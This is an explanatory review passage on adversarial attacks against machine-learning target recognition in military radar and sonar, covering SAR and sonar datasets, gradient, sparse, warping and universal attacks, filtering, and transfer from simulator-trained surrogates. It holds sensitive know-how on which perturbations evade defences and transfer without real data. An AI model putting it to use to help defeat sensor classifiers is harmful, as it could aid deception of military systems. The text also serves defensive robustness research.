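# Adversarial perturbations against machine-learning target recognition in radar and sonar, and the defences

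## How radar and sonar classifiers work, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software uses sensor data to assign a detected object to a class, such as a truck or a tanker. In radar and sonar research, neural networks now do much of this classification because they learn the distinguishing features from labelled examples, instead of needing engineers to specify them. Someone who knows how a network responds to its input can often find a small change to that input that makes the network answer wrongly, even though the image or recording looks much the same. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and ordinary noise rarely has the same effect.

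### From sensor to label

A sensor is active if it transmits and listens for the echo, and passive if it only listens. Of the five kinds of input relevant here, only passive sonar spectrograms come from passive sensors. SAR images, range profiles, micro-Doppler spectrograms and side-scan sonar images all come from active ones.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a high-resolution image. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps from echo to label. At high radio frequencies, the echo from a vehicle is close to the sum of distinct echoes from parts of it, called scatterers. The radar samples this sum over a band of frequencies and a narrow range of viewing angles. A processor then moves the samples onto a rectangular grid, weights them to suppress ripples around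 each bright point in the image, and takes a two-dimensional inverse Fourier transform. The classifier usually receives only the magnitude of the result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its layers turn those pixels into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

The bandwidth of a radar signal limits how finely the image resolves range. Two scatterers a distance d apart along the line of sight return echoes separated in time by 2d/c, where c is the speed of light and the factor of 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A signal of bandwidth B can separate echoes about 1/B apart in time. Setting 2d/c equal to 1/B gives a range resolution of c/(2B). For a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz, that is 3 × 10⁸ / (2 × 0.59 × 10⁹), or about 0.25 m, so a vehicle seven metres long spans fewer than thirty resolution cells.

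A high-resolution range profile keeps only one of the image's two dimensions. Long-range radars scan too much area too quickly to process a full grid for every object, so they add up the echoes in each range cell across the beam (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, 2026). The result is a single row of numbers that gives echo strength at each distance. Strong reflectors make peaks, and weakly reflecting parts of a ship make dips (*Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles*, 2026). The row changes a lot as the target turns, and two different ships can produce nearly the same one. On a set of 93 ships, Brient and colleagues raised one network's accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% just by giving it the target's angle relative to the radar.

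Micro-Doppler spectrograms record motion. An object approaching at speed v raises the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 10 GHz, a speed of one metre per second raises it by about 67 Hz. Rotor blades and swinging limbs add their own shifts to that of the body. The processor divides a long series of echoes into short overlapping windows and takes the Fourier transform of each to produce an image with time on one axis and speed on the other.

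Radio waves die out quickly in water, so underwater sensing relies on sound. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) describes how a side-scan sonar sends pulses to both sides of a moving vehicle. The delay of each echo gives distance and its strength gives brightness, and the lines build up into an image of the seabed as the vehicle moves. Range resolution is still c/2B, but c is now the speed of sound, about 1,500 m/s, so a bandwidth of 3 kHz gives the same 0.25 m resolution for which the radar needed 590 MHz. The images are noisy because echoes bounce off the surface and the bottom, other sonars interfere, and the vehicle itself makes noise.

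Passive sonar picks up sound with hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, used recordings from hydrophones about 100 m down in the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada. They cut the sound into five-second samples and turned each into a spectrogram, a picture of frequency against time. In one version they grouped the frequencies into mel bands, which widen as pitch rises. They then resized the picture to a square of 224 or 256 pixels and passed it to an image network pretrained on photographs. Because this last step is ordinary image classification, attacks and defences developed for photographs can be applied with little change to the code, though they may not carry over to the physics of underwater sound.

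### The data sets, and why they flatter

Most of the radar research uses MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten ground vehicle types. In the usual split, which Peng and colleagues follow, a network is trained on 2,747 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below horizontal) of 17 degrees and tested on 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees. Some papers use a larger release with 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, so scores from different papers do not always come from the same test. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) also use FUSAR-Ship, a collection of SAR ship images.

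Two degrees is a very small difference, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the training and test images also share almost all their azimuth angles (the compass directions of view) and the same background. Nearly every test image therefore closely resembles a training image, and a network that merely matches similar images will score well. Consistent with this, the smallest of the eight networks that Peng and colleagues trained, with about 300,000 parameters, tied for the best score, 98.1%, with one of 129 million.

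Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much the background contributes to recognition accuracy. A modern network scored 99.1% on full MSTAR images. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, including the vehicle, and trained and tested again on the remaining frame of clutter. Accuracy was still 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The vehicle alone was enough for 98.5%, so the network can recognise vehicles, but it can also classify most of the test images from the background alone.

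Accuracy drops when the scene changes. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, the same kind of network reached 96.8% on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on new scenes to 30.8%. Viewing angle also matters. With the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya found average accuracies of 57%, 39% and 26% when the nearest training angle was 15, 30 and 45 degrees away. These numbers come from a harder task than MSTAR's, with four times as many classes, but they suggest that a two-degree gap is an easy test for a classifier.

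Passive sonar has a similar problem. The two usual data sets are ShipsEar, with 90 recordings of 11 vessel types and about 3.1 hours of sound, and DeepShip, with 265 vessels in four classes and about 47 hours. Researchers cut the recordings into short segments, and if they split these at random, neighbouring seconds of sound from the same ship end up in both the training and test sets. Readers often can't check for this overlap. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier study had disclosed its split, and *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) notes that the processed version of ShipsEar lacks the identifiers needed to rule out an overlap.

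The same ship can appear in several recordings, so keeping each recording entirely in the training or test set does not fully solve the problem. Hashemi and colleagues compared a random split of DeepShip's recordings with one that kept all recordings of a vessel in the same set. Accuracy with mel spectrograms fell from 71.0% to 58.8% when they split by vessel. On VTUAD, a related dataset whose usual split scatters one-second segments across the sets, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 41.6%.

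If a classifier relies on the grass around a tank, an attacker can fool it by perturbing the grass as well as the tank. If a defence keeps, say, 80% accuracy under attack on MSTAR, that figure is presumably inflated too, because every test image has a nearly identical one in the training set.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write x for the input, y for its true class and f(x) for the classifier's label. An adversarial example is a changed input x′ with

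f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The difference x′ − x is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the evaluation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the answer the attacker chose, such as "truck" for a tank. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing defences normally test them against untargeted attacks, since a classifier that withstands those also withstands targeted ones.

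The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Three are common:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The l0 norm is the number of pixels changed. (Strictly it isn't a norm, but the name has stuck.)

A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. In an image of 88 by 88 pixels, the size of the MSTAR crops, shifting every pixel by 1/255 (one grey level in an 8-bit image) gives an l-infinity size of 0.004, an l2 size of 0.35 and an l0 size of 7,744. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in all three norms. A defence built for one of these changes may do nothing against the other, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε.

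In radar and sonar, the same perturbation budget can allow very different physical changes depending on how the signal is scaled, a difficulty that photographs mostly lack. The usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues take from image research. On a SAR magnitude image scaled to its brightest pixel, 8/255 corresponds to an echo about 30 decibels below the strongest one. On a spectrogram that maps a 90-decibel range to the interval from 0 to 1, it allows a change of up to 2.8 decibels in every cell, or up to 38% in amplitude.

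In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined minimum, because a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. They also point out the usually unstated assumption that the attacker can edit the classifier's input directly. Much of the radar literature makes this assumption. A digital attack adds a perturbation to recorded data without checking that a real signal could produce it, whereas a physics-constrained attack uses only perturbations that could reach the sensor according to a model of echoes or sound.

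### Why tiny changes add up

The standard explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs nothing more than a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

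ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 88 × 88 = 7,744 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score moves by 7,744 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.30. No pixel has changed by more than one grey level, yet any image whose score lay within 0.30 of the decision boundary can end up on the wrong side.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, about 0.0034. The chosen perturbation produces a shift 88 times as large. This is why a classifier can perform well in trials with heavy noise and still be fooled by a much fainter change that was chosen deliberately.

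Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. They supported this with a one-step attack that treats the network as linear around the given input and works on a range of models. However, a model with more inputs might learn smaller weights, which would lower m, and if m shrank in proportion to 1/n, the effect would stop growing. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found in experiments that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rose. They leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry or in the design of the networks.

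Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns the one-step attack into a repeated one. For the l-infinity norm the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

L is the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack changes every pixel by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and the cycle repeats.

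Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard benchmark attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is still a conjecture, based on small images of digits and everyday objects, and they did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that PGD misses.

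### What the attacker knows

To compute the gradient that PGD uses, an attacker needs access to the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces already open to ordinary users. That is true of a cloud service, but a classifier aboard a ship or an aircraft has no public interface. An outsider would more likely depend on transfer, in which a perturbation made for one classifier also works against a different one.

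Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should work even against attackers who know its design, a principle borrowed from cryptography. A classifier that withstands white-box attacks (made with that knowledge) also withstands black-box attacks (made without it), but the reverse is not always true.

### Jamming and echo reduction are something else

Militaries have interfered with radar and sonar for as long as they have used them. A jammer sends energy into the receiver, either noise that buries the echo or false signals that imitate one. This corrupts the measurement, regardless of the software that processes it. Some researchers study how to classify targets despite jamming. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), for example, is a network for jointly recognising the target and the jamming from a range profile.

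Echo reduction changes the object so that it reflects less. Under the standard radar equation, detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects, so cutting the reflection sixteenfold halves the distance at which a given radar can detect it. The equivalent for passive sonar is making a ship quieter.

An adversarial perturbation causes a classifier to mislabel an object that the sensor still detects and images as usual. The distinction between this and hiding or jamming the object is not always sharp, since an added scatterer produces a real echo and, if anything, makes the object brighter. But the distinction matters for defence, because retraining a classifier will not recover an echo that never rose above the noise, and a filter that removes strong interference will not necessarily remove a change 30 decibels below the target's brightest point.

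### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack papers report the fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Defence papers report clean accuracy, on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, under a stated attack. Converting between fooling rate and robust accuracy is easy only if one knows which inputs were attacked. Peng and colleagues attacked 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight of their networks had classified correctly. This ensures that the attack caused each error, but it also excludes the borderline images, on which attacks presumably succeed most easily.

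If an attack fools a classifier on 60% of all test inputs, robust accuracy is 40%. If the 60% counts only inputs that were classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy is 0.4 times clean accuracy. For a classifier with 98% clean accuracy, the two results are close, at 40% and 39%. For a ship classifier with 58.8% clean accuracy, the level achievable on DeepShip without leakage, they are 40% and 24%.

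Robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. PGD can fail to find a perturbation that exists, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker. Some defences can inadvertently inflate this figure by flattening or scrambling the gradient that PGD follows, which makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them.

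Researchers therefore insist on testing defences with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, which uses knowledge of that defence and respects only the stated limits on the attacker. Defences evaluated without such attacks have a poor record, and those evaluated with weak ones have not done much better. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which their designers had evaluated with adaptive attacks, and broke every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Automated tools cannot replace attacks designed for a specific defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a widely used suite of attacks succeeded 52% of the time on a set of small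 photographs, while an attack fitted to the defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Reporting attacks separately can overstate a classifier's robust accuracy. Suppose two attacks each fool 30% of the test images, with no overlap. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but a defender needs to know the accuracy against an attacker who can use whichever attack works on each image, which is 40%.

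## Perturbing recorded radar data

Most published attacks on radar classifiers change data that a radar has already recorded. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists fourteen studies of attacks on SAR images. Nine cover only white-box attacks, and thirteen use the MSTAR dataset. The methods come largely from research on photographs. They differ mainly in what they keep small: the change to each pixel, the total change, the number of pixels changed or, in one attack from 2026, the distance that parts of the image move.

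### Gradient steps

A gradient attack fixes the size of the change in advance and searches for the change of that size that most increases the classifier's error. In 2022, Peng and colleagues compared several of these attacks with other kinds on their eight networks and 1,000 MSTAR images. They set the budgets to cause about as much disturbance as their own attack, which adds simulated scatterers to the image. To match one scatterer, they used an l-infinity budget of about 0.8/255, which is a tenth of the usual 8/255 and less than one grey level. A single gradient step of this size fooled the networks 32.2% of the time on average, and PGD fooled them 42.4% of the time.

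Results for individual networks varied widely around the average. PGD fooled MobileNetV2 on every image, ShuffleNetV2 on 99.2% and DenseNet121 on 87.8%, but AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, on only 2.3%. Accuracy on unaltered test images did not predict this difference, since all four networks scored between 96.9% and 98.1%.

Part of the explanation seems to be that some of these networks are brittle in general. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022) used the same eight designs and included random noise as a control. In one set of trials, unoptimised uniform noise fooled ShuffleNetV2 on 72.9% of images, DenseNet121 on 62.9% and MobileNetV2 on 44.4%, but never fooled AConvNet. The three networks that did worst against noise also did worst against PGD, so a high fooling rate on them is weak evidence that the attack is strong. But when Peng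 and colleagues raised PGD's budget to 4/255, still half the usual value, the fooling rate on AConvNet rose from 2.3% to about 58%.

### The smallest change that works

DeepFool and C&W (named after its designers, Carlini and Wagner) turn the problem around. They set no budget, and look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score s(x) = w·x + b, that change has an exact formula:

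δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖².

It moves the input straight to the decision boundary, a distance of |s(x)| / ‖w‖ in the l2 norm, and the slightest further push changes the label. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, takes this step, and repeats until the label changes. C&W minimises a sum instead:

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ).

Here g is a penalty that stays positive until the classifier gives the wrong answer, and c sets the penalty's weight relative to the size of the change.

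In the 2022 comparison, DeepFool fooled the eight networks 96.1% of the time on average, and C&W 99.8%. Nearly every image therefore had an adversarial example close enough for these attacks to find. The figures do not show that either attack is better than PGD, because C&W could change an image by as much as was required, while PGD's changes had to stay below one grey level.

### A few pixels, or the speckle

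Sparse attacks limit how many pixels they change but let each one change a lot. The limit matched to one scatterer was 50 of the 7,744 pixels in an 88 by 88 image. A version of PGD adapted to this limit fooled the networks 65.6% of the time, and Sparse-RS, a random search that needs only the classifier's scores, fooled them 55.9% of the time. Peng and colleagues note that the altered pixels look abrupt and have no physical connection with the target.

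Speckle is the grainy pattern in SAR images caused by echoes from many small reflectors within one resolution cell reinforcing or cancelling each other. Peng and colleagues had earlier designed the speckle-variant attack, which manipulates this pattern. The version in their comparison smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels before each step, so it makes broad changes instead of pixel-by-pixel ones. It fooled the networks 80.0% of the time on average and each network at least 69.3% of the time, varying much less between networks than PGD did.

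However, the speckle attack also had an l2 budget of 2.87, about ten times PGD's. Changing every pixel of an 88 by 88 image by PGD's budget of 0.82/255 gives an l2 size of 88 × 0.82/255, or about 0.28. The mismatch comes from how Peng and colleagues derived the budgets. A scatterer concentrates its energy in a few pixels, so its average change per pixel, which they used for PGD, is small, while its l2 size, which they used for the speckle attack, is large. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but the gap between 42.4% and 80.0% reflects the budgets at least as much as the methods.

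### Warping the image

*SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is hard to make an attack on SAR images both effective and inconspicuous. The information in these images is sparse, with a few bright returns describing the vehicle and dark, fairly uniform clutter filling most of the rest. The paper argues that an effective perturbation therefore often has to be more visible than it would be in a photograph. Arithmetic supports the point about visibility, since adding 8 grey levels brightens a mid-grey pixel of 128 by 6% but a clutter pixel of 16 by 50%.

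The other part, that SAR classifiers need larger perturbations, is harder to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which changes of less than one grey level almost always fooled two of the networks. It may hold for more robust networks, or for perturbations that must still work after later processing.

Their attack, space-reweighted adversarial warping (SRAW), bends the image without adding anything to it. The method places a coarse grid of control points over the image and uses a smooth function to shift every pixel as the points move, as if the image were printed on a thin flexible sheet. It uses the gradient to move the points in ways that raise the classifier's error. SRAW allows only small movements in the centre, where the vehicle is, and larger ones around it. This exploits the classifiers' tendency to use background clutter as evidence, which Shaya measured on the same data set.

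On eight networks SRAW succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, from 70.6% on ConvNeXt to 85.9% on a Swin transformer. The best of the eight competing attacks averaged 74.1%, and PGD 73.0%. Zhang and colleagues measured visibility in three ways:

- SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images. SRAW scored 0.572, the best of the nine attacks, though C&W was close behind at 0.563.
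- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and lower is better. SRAW scored 0.293, clearly ahead of PGD, the runner-up, at 0.344.
- PSNR depends only on the size of the pixel changes, and higher is better. SRAW came fifth, with 30.1 decibels against PGD's 31.5.

A PSNR of 30.1 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 8/255, so SRAW's perturbation is no smaller than an ordinary attack's, but two of the three measures penalise it less. A radar analyst might not notice it less, since researchers developed LPIPS to match people's judgements of photographs.

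The comparison with C&W is also open to doubt. C&W should find the smallest adversarial change for nearly every image, as it did in 2022. Here it succeeded only 69.6% of the time and altered the images more than PGD did, with a PSNR of 29.0. Zhang and colleagues probably ran a weakened form of it, and SRAW's lead of four or five percentage points is small enough for such choices to matter.

SRAW withstood defences better than PGD did. On a ResNet, JPEG compression cut PGD's success rate from 79.1% to 46.2%, but SRAW's only from 81.7% to 78.6%, because compression discards fine detail and a smooth warp contains little of it. Adversarial training with PGD examples worked better against SRAW, reducing its success rate to 63.0%, still well above PGD's 48.3% against the same network. The training examples contained small changes in pixel values but no warps. Zhang and colleagues concede that producing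 such a warp physically remains challenging. It would require displacing the echoes from the ground as well as those from the vehicle.

Su, Quan and Cai (2025), in *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR*, optimise their attack for both effect and concealment. The attack combines several image transformations and surrogate networks, and it cut average recognition accuracy to 8.96% across the combinations they tried. They then used an object-detection network to locate the point at which the perturbations became noticeable. At that point the attack was weaker, with accuracy at 28.81% and an LPIPS of 0.407.

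### Range profiles and micro-Doppler

Far fewer researchers have attacked range profiles. Gao and colleagues list four studies, three of which used the same three aircraft: a Yak-42 airliner, an An-26 transport and a small Cessna jet. The fourth used profiles reconstructed from MSTAR. Three of the attacks alter every range cell, and Gao and colleagues criticise them for not considering whether a real echo could produce such changes. The other alters only certain cells, which they consider more realistic, but it does not account for the target's orientation. This is a serious omission because the profile may be quite different once the target turns away from the angle used to compute the perturbation.

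Gait recognition identifies people from the Doppler shifts of their moving limbs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Gait Recognition Based on Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, Yang and Yang (2026) attempted the harder task of making a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect give a particular wrong answer. They argue that methods developed for photographs do poorly here because people's gait signatures are so alike that a perturbation aimed at one class easily produces another. Their method accounts for relations between classes and concentrates on the parts of the spectrogram that carry most of the identifying information. In tests with seven networks, it beat the strongest competing attack by about 7% on a gait data set and 4% on an identity data set.

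Like the range-profile attacks, this one edits the classifier's input, in this case a spectrogram. Each radar sample falls within several overlapping time windows, so neighbouring columns of the spectrogram cannot change independently, and an arbitrarily edited spectrogram may not correspond to any signal.

### What filtering removes

Real processing chains add noise, smooth images and resize them. Peng and colleagues applied such steps to their attacked images and counted how many still fooled the networks. The table gives average fooling rates in per cent. For attacks with a budget, it uses the results at the one-scatterer level.

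| Attack | No processing | Random noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.4 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| C&W | 99.8 | 19.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Sparse-RS | 55.9 | 52.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Speckle-variant | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

C&W drops from the most successful attack in the table to the least successful after a Gaussian filter, a mild blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. C&W minimises the perturbation needed to change the classification, so it moves the classifier's score only just past the decision boundary. Suppose the score starts a distance M from that boundary. If a minimal attack shifts it by 1.01M, any processing that removes more than about 1% of the shift returns the image to its correct class. An attack that shifts the score by 4M can lose up to three quarters of that shift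 and still succeed.

PGD uses its whole budget, so it withstood random noise better than C&W. It failed against the blur because the gradient signs it follows often alternate between neighbouring pixels. A Gaussian filter three pixels wide, which Peng and colleagues used on their smallest images, shrinks a checkerboard pattern to about 1% of its strength but leaves a broad patch of uniform brightening almost intact. The speckle attack makes broad changes of this kind, but it also started with ten times PGD's l2 size, so smoothness alone cannot explain why it survived the blur better.

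A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated outliers. This is why the sparse attack, which noise hardly affects, disappears in the last column.

The filters themselves probably cause few of the mistakes counted in the speckle attack's 77.0%. After the Gaussian filter, the networks misclassified only 0.2% of the C&W images, so blurring alone must do very little harm.

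This makes filtering look like an excellent and nearly free defence, but the attacks in the table were not adaptive. Peng and colleagues computed each perturbation first and applied the filter afterwards. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it when computing the gradient, since a blur is just a weighted sum, and would then tend to find changes that pass through it. (Filtering can also serve as a check on inputs, by comparing the classifier's answers before and after.)

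### Why surviving a filter is not enough

The filter test in the last row of the table starts from an image that already contains the perturbation and checks whether the perturbation survives further processing. It does not show whether any arrangement of echoes could have produced the perturbation, so it is not evidence that the speckle attack would work in the field.

Perturbations computed on recorded images are hard to reproduce with real radar echoes. In Peng and colleagues' model of the MSTAR radar, the processor turns 85 by 85 frequency samples into an image of 128 by 128 pixels, so every echo spreads into neighbouring pixels and an attacker cannot set each pixel separately. Echoes also add according to their phases, while the classifier receives only the magnitude of the sum. To darken a pixel, an attacker would have to stop part of the scene from reflecting or cancel its echo with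 another of equal strength and opposite phase. Speckle depends on the radar's exact position, so a change computed from one recorded image is specific to that viewpoint.

Smoothness alone does not make a perturbation meet any of these conditions. The figure for the simulated scatterers, which follow a model of radar echoes, fell from 53.7% to 43.0% after the Gaussian filter. The speckle attack kept a larger share of its original figure, so resistance to filtering does not rank the two attacks by physical plausibility.

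### How much the attacker must know

The fooling rates so far are for a white-box attacker. If the attacker must instead build the perturbation on a surrogate, a substitute for the real classifier, the attack works only if the perturbation transfers to the real one. In the 2022 comparison, perturbations made for one network fooled the others at average rates of 0.7% for C&W, about 1.3% for PGD, 5.1% for DeepFool, 25.7% for three simulated scatterers, 38.3% for the speckle attack and 44.3% for the sparse version of PGD.

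Minimal perturbations transfer badly for much the same reason that they fail after filtering. Two networks trained on the same images have slightly different decision boundaries, so a change that only just crosses one boundary will usually fall short of the other. PGD's 1.3% transfer rate was measured with a budget below 1.5/255. When the same research group tested transfer again two years later with a budget of 16/255, PGD transferred 51.9% of the time, and the best method 79.5%. The data set and most of the networks had changed too, but a budget more than ten times as large is the obvious explanation. A perturbation of that size is about 24 decibels below the brightest point in the image and is visible to a viewer.

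Attackers can also tailor the surrogate's gradient to the kind of network they expect to face. *MAS-PD* does this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. It leaves out the gradient of the step that relates the patches. It also ignores some patches at each iteration, which gave a higher success rate than using them all.

### Attacks built from simulated data

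Even in transfer attacks, researchers usually give the attacker a large advantage by training the surrogate model on the same images as the target model. An attacker outside a military programme is unlikely to have those images, but may well have a radar simulator and a three-dimensional model of a truck.

*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* considered an attacker with no access to the classifier or its training data. The attacker trains a surrogate on simulated images and uses it to compute a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern added to every image. The simulated set contained bulldozers, cars, Humvees, tanks and trucks, and did not match MSTAR's ten types one for one. At a budget of 16/255, one pattern fooled the eight networks 64.6% of the time on average.

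Filtering hardly helps against these patterns. In one set of trials, the average fooling rate was 62% without filtering and 64% with a median filter. On AConvNet, the filter raised the rate from 38.3% to 55.0%. However, some of the patterns' success was on three networks that random noise also fools.

The average also hides large differences between vehicles. In those same trials, the pattern fooled each network on at least 78 of 100 images of the 2S1, a rocket launcher. Seven of the eight networks misread the T-72 tank on no more than 24 of 100 images, and three of them never misread it. According to the study, the pattern contains features of a few dominant classes, mainly the T-72 and the BMP-2 troop carrier, and pulls other vehicles towards those labels. A vehicle that already belongs to a dominant class is pulled towards the correct label. A fooling rate averaged over classes can therefore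 badly understate the danger for some targets and overstate it for others.

*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of simulated data. It used SAMPLE, a public set from the US Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 pairs of real and simulated radar images, each pair showing one of ten vehicle types from the same angle. The researchers trained eleven target networks on the real images and a surrogate, a ResNet-18, on the simulated ones. They then used the surrogate to compute a perturbation for each simulated image, added it to the matching real image, and checked whether the target networks still recognised the vehicle. Random noise with the same budget of 16/255 fooled the networks on fewer than 0.2% of images, so the brittleness that complicates the MSTAR results is absent here.

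Standard attacks succeed about half as often when the attacker has to train the surrogate on simulated data instead of real data. PGD fooled the targets 51.9% of the time on average with real data and 25.0% with simulated data. Five other attacks lost between 41% and 50% of their success, and the best of the six had a 42.5% success rate with simulated data.

Peng and colleagues then recovered most of the loss without using any real images. They reasoned that an attack should carry over if the surrogate's gradient points in a stable direction. They therefore adjusted the surrogate so that its gradient on a simulated image stayed similar when they added noise to the image. The noisy copy stood in for the real image, which they assumed the attacker didn't have. PGD's average success rose from 25.0% to 47.4%, and from 39.0% to 52.7% with a ConvNeXt surrogate. With a stronger attack, the adjusted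 ConvNeXt surrogate reached 58.3%. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) adds a stage in which the attacker generates a more uniform set of substitute images for adjusting the surrogate, and reports better transfer than earlier methods.

A surrogate classifier that recognises real targets poorly can still generate effective attacks. The unadjusted surrogate recognised 66.5% of the real vehicles, and its attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. Training it on noisy images raised recognition to 90.9% but lowered attack success to 17.6%. With the full adjustment, the surrogate recognised only 46.8% of real vehicles, but its attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time (averaged over repeated runs). A defender therefore can't judge the threat by how well an adversary's simulator-trained classifier would recognise real targets.

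The experiment favours the attacker in some respects. The attacker knows the ten classes and has a simulated image from the correct angle for every real one. Peng and colleagues argue that an adversary could work out the viewing geometry, frequency and resolution from intelligence and received signals, but knowing these roughly is easier than matching each image. Success fell when they trained the surrogate and the targets on different random 70% portions of the data. Degrading the simulated images with speckle or blur made little difference. Because the data set is small, they also trained the targets on all 1,345 real images and attacked those same images, so the results do not directly measure success on images the targets had not seen. The attacks are also still digital. When they replaced the pixel changes with three simulated scatterers, in a test on 100 images and four target networks,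 success averaged 26.3%, or 35.3% with the adjusted surrogate.

Keeping a classifier and its training data secret is still worthwhile because it denies the attacker the near-certain success of white-box methods and stops them from checking whether a perturbation works. With the adjusted ResNet-18 surrogate, PGD's success varied from 29% to 68% depending on the target network, and an attacker who had never seen the target could not know which figure applied. But based on these results, secrecy alone would have left the average target network wrong on about half the attacked images, even though the attacker had never seen a real radar image of the vehicles.

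## Radar perturbations that obey the physics of echoes

An attacker who cannot access a radar's processor can change its images only by changing the echoes it receives. This rules out nearly all the pixel patterns that digital attacks produce. An added object, an altered surface or a transmitted signal can still change the image, and several research groups have looked for perturbations of this kind that fool a classifier. They have found many for SAR, all in simulation.

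### From echoes to an image

The simplest model of an echo treats the reflector as a single point. At radio frequency f and viewing angle φ, the radar receives

A exp(−j4πf(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c).

A is the strength of the echo, c is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1. The point lies a distance x along the radar's central line of sight and y across it, both measured from the middle of the scene. φ is the angle by which the radar has moved round from that central line. The exponential has size 1 and gives the phase, which is how far through its cycle the wave is when it returns.

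The phase depends on distance. Seen from angle φ, the reflector is x cos φ + y sin φ farther away than the middle of the scene. The wave covers this extra distance twice, out and back, and one wavelength is c/f, so the wave goes through 2f(x cos φ + y sin φ)/c extra cycles. Each cycle adds 2π of phase, which gives the 4π in the formula.

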